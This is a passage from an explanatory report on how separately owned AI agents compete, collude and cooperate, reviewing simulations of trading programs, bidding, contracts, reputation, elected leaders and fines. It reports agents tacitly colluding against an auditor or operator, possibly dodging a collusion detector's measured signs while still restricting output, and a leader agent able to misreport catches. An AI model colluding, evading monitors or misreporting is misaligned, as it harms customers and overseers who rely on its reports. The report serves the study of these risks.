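Trading programs can also harm a market by competing too little. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which programs that learned by trial and error came to trade less aggressively against one another, without any agreement to do so. The programs earned more than they would have under competition.

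This example shows why holding back is profitable. Suppose two programs have information that a share priced at $100 is worth $109, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Each program buys | Final price | Profit per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 3,000 shares | $106.00 | $9,000 |
| Holding back | 2,250 shares | $104.50 | $10,125 |

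As with the pricing agents, each program could earn more in a single round by buying more while the other limits its purchases. If both keep limiting their purchases, investors who sell to them receive less, and the price reflects less of the programs' information about the share.

### What authorities have warned about and what they cannot see

Financial authorities have mostly warned about what could happen. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national authorities, warned that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. A 2025 report on AI from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system, raised concerns about market concentration, according to Hansen and Lee. A member of the US Federal Reserve Board discussed AI's risks to financial stability in a 2026 speech.

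*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites estimates that one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and that three companies received 88% of businesses' spending on AI models. These figures cover all kinds of use, so they do not show how many trades depend on each model.

Researchers already have ways to measure whether investors crowd into the same trades, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by AI agents. To do so, researchers would need to know which trades the agents had made.

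Supplier concentration may also be the wrong thing to monitor. Kohli simulated 240 economies in which AI agents managed clients' savings. An index based on the agents' total buying and selling, public returns, and an estimate of how much trades move prices explained 56% of the variation in extreme selling in the next period, while supplier concentration explained none. Firms could report their totals without revealing individual trades by using the kind of masking described for banks that train a fraud model together.

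### Varying the rules as well as the models

Circuit breakers halt trading after a sharp fall, such as a 7% drop in the US market in a day. A pause gives buyers time to return, as it did in the flash crash, but a fund still over its risk limit has to sell when trading resumes.

Stress tests, which estimate a firm's losses in an imagined crisis, can reveal this danger if they include other firms' reactions. In the earlier example, a test of one fund would show that it has to sell $215 million, but only a test of all 20 would show that they have to sell $4.3 billion in total.

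A single firm can also use varied models. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which 21 agents propose portfolios by different methods and then criticise one another's proposals. One agent has to propose a portfolio that differs as much as possible from the average of the others while keeping a reasonable balance of risk and return. But if rival firms all bought this system and gave it the same data, they could still end up with similar portfolios, even though each firm would have varied advice.

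In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients across more model suppliers changed extreme market-wide losses by only 0.2%. Giving agents different risk settings, spreading their sales over several days and adding a circuit breaker for their trading together cut those losses by 63%. The models' outputs mostly led agents to move money from one share to another, whereas the automatic risk rules made them sell everything at once.

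That result depends partly on how Kohli built the simulation, which let the models' opinions shift portfolios only slightly from each client's standard mix. If agents could move all of a client's money into cash because of a news story, the choice of model would probably matter more. Even in the simulation, having few suppliers made individual shares more crowded and increased the damage that one compromised supplier could do.

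Competition makes it harder to keep models different. A firm that deliberately uses a weaker model may lose clients, and results from Ross and colleagues suggest the best models trade alike even when they come from different developers.

Regulation can also lead firms to act on the same risk estimates. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, a VoxEU article by Danielsson and co-authors, criticised the Basel II bank rules for building on the "best practice" of individual firms. A method that protects one bank can endanger the others if they all use it and have to sell when it indicates danger.

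Varying the selling rules seems easier because firms could keep their preferred models. In Kohli's simulation, it had no measurable cost for clients overall. But a firm that spreads its sales over a week may get lower prices than rivals that sell on the first day. Each firm would therefore prefer the others to wait, even if they would all lose less by selling slowly.

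## Rules and mechanisms that help separately owned agents cooperate

It is safe for a fund to sell slowly only if it can count on its rivals to do the same. Promises of this kind are a central subject of cooperative AI, a research programme that Dafoe and colleagues proposed in 2020. They wrote that agents need four things to cooperate: an understanding of what others want and will do, ways to communicate, ways to make credible commitments, and institutions such as markets and laws. Hammond and colleagues later listed commitment problems among seven factors that can lead agents to fail together. Some researchers try to make agents more considerate through training or instructions. That works only if every owner wants a considerate agent, so remedies for separately owned agents mostly change the rules under which the agents interact.

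### Charging for the resource

A price can keep agents within a resource's capacity without anyone having to judge whose job matters most. The mathematician Frank Kelly described a simple rule for computer networks in 1997. Each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives

share of the resource = its bid / the sum of all bids.

The shares always add up to one, so the agents cannot overload the resource.

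Suppose the airline, the drug developer and the insurer from the first section divide their cluster's ten slots this way, and each could use all ten. With the values and bids in the table, no company can gain by changing its bid if the other two keep theirs.

| Company | Value of a slot | Bid | Slots | Gain after paying | Gain if all three halved their bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $28.00 | $70 | 5 | $70 | $105 |
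| Drug developer | $20.00 | $42 | 3 | $18 | $39 |
| Insurer | $17.50 | $28 | 2 | $7 | $21 |

The slots cost $14 each and produce $235 of value. They would produce $280 if the airline had them all, so the rule wastes 16% of the possible value. The airline keeps its bid low because a higher bid would also raise the price of the slots it already gets. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier theory that this kind of restraint can waste at most a quarter of the possible value.

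The last column shows another weakness. If all three companies halve their bids, they get the same slots for half the money, and the operator loses $70.

Yao and colleagues tested whether agents using Gemini Pro would do this. Agents instructed to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium, which for two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 meant bidding 0.5 and gaining 0.5 each. When agents were instead told that everyone would gain by lowering bids together, and were given suggestions for how to signal this and punish a rival that refused, they cut their bids sharply. If both bid 0.1, each would gain 0.9.

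Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, but their measure of social welfare counts only the bidders' gains. An operator that relies on the bids for income would call it collusion. The prompt also gave the agents most of the plan, so the result is weak evidence that they would find the plan themselves. In games with more than two agents, the plan failed when the agents saw only the total of all bids, although that total was enough to calculate their own payoffs. An operator might therefore make collusion harder by publishing only the total.

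A bid also depends on how much money an owner has. If a hospital can spend $20 and an advertiser $180, the advertiser gets nine of the ten slots, even if the hospital's job is more urgent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, so that bids reflect priorities more than wealth. But a hospital with thousands of patients would then have the same budget as a person booking a holiday. And an owner who registers ten agents would get ten budgets unless the operator knows who owns each one.

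### Contracts, mediators and repeated dealings

Owners can also change what their agents gain from breaking a promise. In the game from the first section, two companies get 3 each if both take a fair share of the cluster and 1 each if both overbook. If only one overbooks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the two companies sign a contract under which a company that overbooks alone pays the other 3. It keeps 2, which is less than it would get by taking a fair share, and the other company gets 3 instead of 0. Each company now does better by taking a fair share, whatever the other does.

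A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It books for any company that delegates the choice to it. It announces in advance that it will book a fair share for each company if both delegate, and will overbook for a company that delegates alone. If the insurer delegates, the airline gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by booking for itself. Delegating is never worse than booking directly, so neither company has to trust the other, but both have to trust the mediator.

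*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that rely on the agents' memory of past behavior. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. A longer version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, which can show whether the partner defected against a cheat or an honest player.

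The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one with the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, each instructed to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediation, the agents wrote proposals, voted on them and played under the winning one.

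A score of 0 in the table means that players earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 1 means as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Mechanism | Score with all models equally common | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation with the longer record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
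| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under any of these mechanisms, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used each mechanism. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was its best choice, and scored 0.24 under mediation.

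The last column comes from a simulation in which owners gradually switch to models that earn more. With a mechanism in place, owners dropped the models that handled it badly, and cooperation became almost complete. Without one, they dropped GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly.

The average for contracts combines very different scores. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 is possible because a player can gain at another's expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An owner could therefore lose money in a group that cooperates well overall.

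The experiment's software also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan. Real companies would need someone to establish that one of them had overbooked and to collect the payment.

Agents that run on the same model might cooperate without such rules and mechanisms, because each could expect its near copy to choose as it does. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a follow-up study in which agents received a score for how similar their partner was. The agents generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score was random or came from a meaningful comparison. They also tended to overestimate how similar other models were to them. A dishonest owner might exploit this by falsely claiming that its agent is a copy.

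### When reputation works

Reputation did badly in CoopEval but worked very well in an experiment that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents using GPT-4o mini met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in words, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to it. It could also gossip about the partner to others. The table shows cooperation rates at the end of the runs, from the study's January 2026 version.

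| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Keeping an investment agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reputation system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

One likely reason for the difference is that these agents could avoid bad partners, whereas CoopEval assigned partners at random. They also turned each meeting into a judgement they could use later, while CoopEval's agents had to interpret raw records. Tewolde suggests that those agents also lacked an agreed norm for reading the records. Giving them a longer record lowered their score.

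The success may not carry over to competing companies. Ren and colleagues gave some agents a preference for the common good from the start. About 90% of the gossip was positive. An owner might gain from spreading false complaints about a rival, but the experiment did not test that. Avoiding a bad partner is also harder when agents share a resource. The airline can refuse to trade with the insurer, but if the insurer overloads the cluster, the airline's jobs slow down too.

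### Elected leaders and self-made laws

A group that cannot exclude anyone may still be able to agree on limits. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the fishing simulation described earlier. In most runs, eight agents shared the lake for up to six cycles. Four of them, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, ran for office. Each candidate wrote a policy, and the candidate with the most votes won. The winner's policy guided everyone, but each agent still chose its own catch.

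Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders, across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it was instructed to be truthful.

| Leader | Runs that lasted all six cycles | Average total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, cares about the group | 90% | 221 |
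| Fixed, competitive | 0% | 101 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections, but those with a competitive permanent leader depleted the lake's fish almost at once. Elections protected groups from this because competitive candidates rarely won. However, elections also made catches less equal, because losing candidates stayed in the group and some took large amounts.

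The comparison overstates what voting achieved. In groups without leaders, all agents had neutral instructions, whereas most groups with elections included at least two members instructed to care about the others. Part of the gain may have come from those members' smaller catches. Faulkner and colleagues also had the leader report the catches to the group, and a leader with a stake in the resource could misreport them.

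In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents pass binding laws. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. The laws were short programs that could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between members or remove a member. Software tested each proposal before the vote, and laws that won a majority took effect automatically.

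With plenty of fish, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake could provide just enough, 5% of groups succeeded with or without laws. When the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, one of 40 groups with laws succeeded and none of the groups without laws did.

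A catch of 28 is enough for exactly four agents, so a group of five could have saved itself by removing one member. Agents often proposed this, but across all three settings they passed only 1.6% of the bills whose preview named someone to remove. Starting with a common fund of 100 units worked better: 27.5% of groups succeeded, nearly all of them with all five members. The fund could cover the final shortage of 7 units a round for longer than the game lasted. Separate owners may also find it easier to compensate a company for using less than to vote to exclude it from the resource. Having agents reason more also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but those groups succeeded by removing members.

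The form of a bill strongly influenced the vote. In a separate test, agents approved removing a member 8.3% of the time when the preview named that member, but 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in explaining their vote, so they had noticed it. Agents approved it about as often whether it would eventually remove them or someone else. A company's agent might therefore vote for a rule that later cuts off its owner, which is a good reason for people to approve such rules themselves.

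### Published rules with fines

Agents that profit from a bad outcome are unlikely to vote against it, so an outside authority may have to set the rules. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where two companies chose how much of two products to make. The companies could collude by dividing the market so that each nearly monopolised one product.

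The authority was a simple program that checked the companies' public output for signs of this. If the evidence recurred, the penalty rose from a warning to a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally to a suspension. Companies that changed course could earn credits to reduce their penalties. All the rules were public, and each company was notified of its status every round.

For a fine to deter a company that cares only about profit, it has to satisfy

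*pS* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the cost of the sanction and *G* is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $100 and leads to a sanction one time in four, the sanction has to cost at least $400.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
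| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

A written ban had no reliable effect. With GPT-5 Mini, the average score even rose from 2.9 to 3.6. But in Keppo and colleagues' pricing study, telling the same model to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. The effect of such an instruction seems to depend on its wording and on the market.

Mixing models did not prevent collusion either. Without rules, pairs that used different companies' models scored an average of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs that used the same model. With sanctions, both kinds of pair averaged about 1.8.

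The result is less conclusive than the drop from 50% to 5.6% suggests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how concentrated the market was and how far each company specialised, and the program used the same measures to decide whom to punish. Companies may have learned to avoid those signs while restricting output in some other way. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines made up part of the fall, so it is unclear how much customers gained. The threat of punishment alone was rarely enough, since the program had to intervene in 81 of 90 runs.

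### Agents that contribute the same whatever the danger

Prices and fines work only if agents respond to them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a game where players faced a shared danger. Six players each had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, there was a chance, known to the players, that a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining units.

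A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20 for certain if the others do the same. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of losing it. The average payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. Players who care only about their average payoff should contribute nothing when *p* is lower, and exactly enough as a group to reach the target when it is higher.

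Five models played in groups of identical copies. With the original prompt, which said the group must reach its target, four models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. The researchers then used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered.

| Average contribution | Original prompt, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
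|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute 20 even at 10% risk, but caution cannot explain contributions at zero risk. Several models gave the right answer when the researchers asked which strategy earned more, but still contributed the same amount. An operator who raises a price or a fine should therefore check whether the agents' behavior changes, instead of asking them whether they understand the increase. The fines in the simulated market did change behavior, perhaps because those agents had a profit goal and received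 a notice about penalties every round.

When a group had no margin, small differences between models could make it miss the target. Gemini groups always reached the target because nearly every agent contributed 2 in every round. Qwen usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents could therefore leave the pool at 118, just short of the target, and such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude groups coped with a Qwen member because they tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to. Owners with different models may therefore want to set a target somewhat above the true minimum. However, Huynh and colleagues also found that agents who contributed less than their neighbors earned more, so a member can still gain by using up the margin that protects the group.

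### Who could set rules for several owners

The researchers in these experiments could impose any rule they liked. Among real companies, the possible rules depend on which of the types of governance described by Reid and colleagues is in place.

A company acting alone can limit how often its agent sends requests, test it against simulated rivals, keep records of its actions and shut it down. But it cannot inspect or stop anyone else's agent, and if it alone takes fewer slots on a shared cluster, its rivals may take more.

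Companies need an agreement wherever they depend on each other's conduct. The agreement can set each company's share, say who gives way, require reports of incidents, and name someone to settle disputes and assign the costs. Such an agreement could have prevented the contest in which a Rust agent chose a test that favored its own language, because the owners would have approved the procedure in advance. An operator such as a marketplace can require companies to accept these terms before they join, although its customers may leave if a competitor has looser rules. A regulator has more power where companies need its permission to operate, as delivery companies need the FAA's.

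An agreement also needs infrastructure, beginning with identity. Each agent's actions must be traceable to an owner who can pay a fine or lose access. A cryptographic key can prove that two messages came from the same agent, but somebody still has to check who owns the key.

Joint testing can find faults that no company would find on its own. The drone companies' test suite does this for the exchange of flight plans. A test for language-model agents would also have to run several owners' agents at once, and companies would have to repeat it after changing models.

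Shared logs let an investigator reconstruct what several agents did to one another. In *Institutional AI*, the authority could add entries to its log but not change old ones, and a digital fingerprint identified the exact version of the rules in force. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that privacy law and the lack of an authority trusted by every party can prevent companies from pooling complete logs. Each company could instead keep its own log in a common format and open the relevant part after an incident.

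Finally, someone has to monitor all the agents together, because actions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination, like the funds' simultaneous sales. The monitor often needs only totals, which companies can report with the masking method that banks use in federated learning.

### How owners could escape or misuse the rules

Reputation is of little use if an owner can discard a bad one. In the cluster game, a company gains 2 by overbooking against a trusting partner, and it can do so again the next night if it can return under a new name. A deposit of more than 2, which a company loses if it cheats, would make this unprofitable. But honest newcomers would have to pay it too, which is hardest for small companies. The operator could instead start newcomers on small jobs, so that they have little to gain from cheating before they build a record.

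With some models, an agent may even get more cooperation under a new name than with a good record. In CoopEval, agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, though this might only be because agents without a history appear early in a game.

A record can also become outdated when an owner changes its agent's model. Affonso found that cooperation can fall sharply between releases, so a reputation system should log major model changes even if the owner and the agent's name stay the same.

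Owners who profit from collusion have no reason to join a system that would fine them. The companies in *Institutional AI* had no choice, but the law would have to require real sellers to take part. Competition law does not yet clearly cover software that learns to keep prices high without an agreement.

These mechanisms can also help sellers collude. In the cluster game, the contract took 3 from a company that overbooked alone. If the two companies were sellers, a similar contract could take 3 from one that undercut its rival, and customers would pay higher prices. A mediator that set both companies' prices could have the same effect. Courts would probably refuse to enforce such a contract, but a program that holds both companies' deposits could collect the payment automatically.

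Shared logs carry a similar risk if rivals can read them, because sellers can keep prices high more easily when they see every price cut. An auditor can use the same logs to detect collusion, so companies should send their entries to the auditor without seeing one another's current entries.

Tewolde lists as an open question whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also making harmful collusion easier. He proposes a "mechanism card" for each design, similar to the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, its test results and any safety failures seen in testing. Those tests would have to measure losses to outsiders. CoopEval counts only the players' payoffs, so two sellers that used a contract to hold prices at the monopoly level would get a perfect score.
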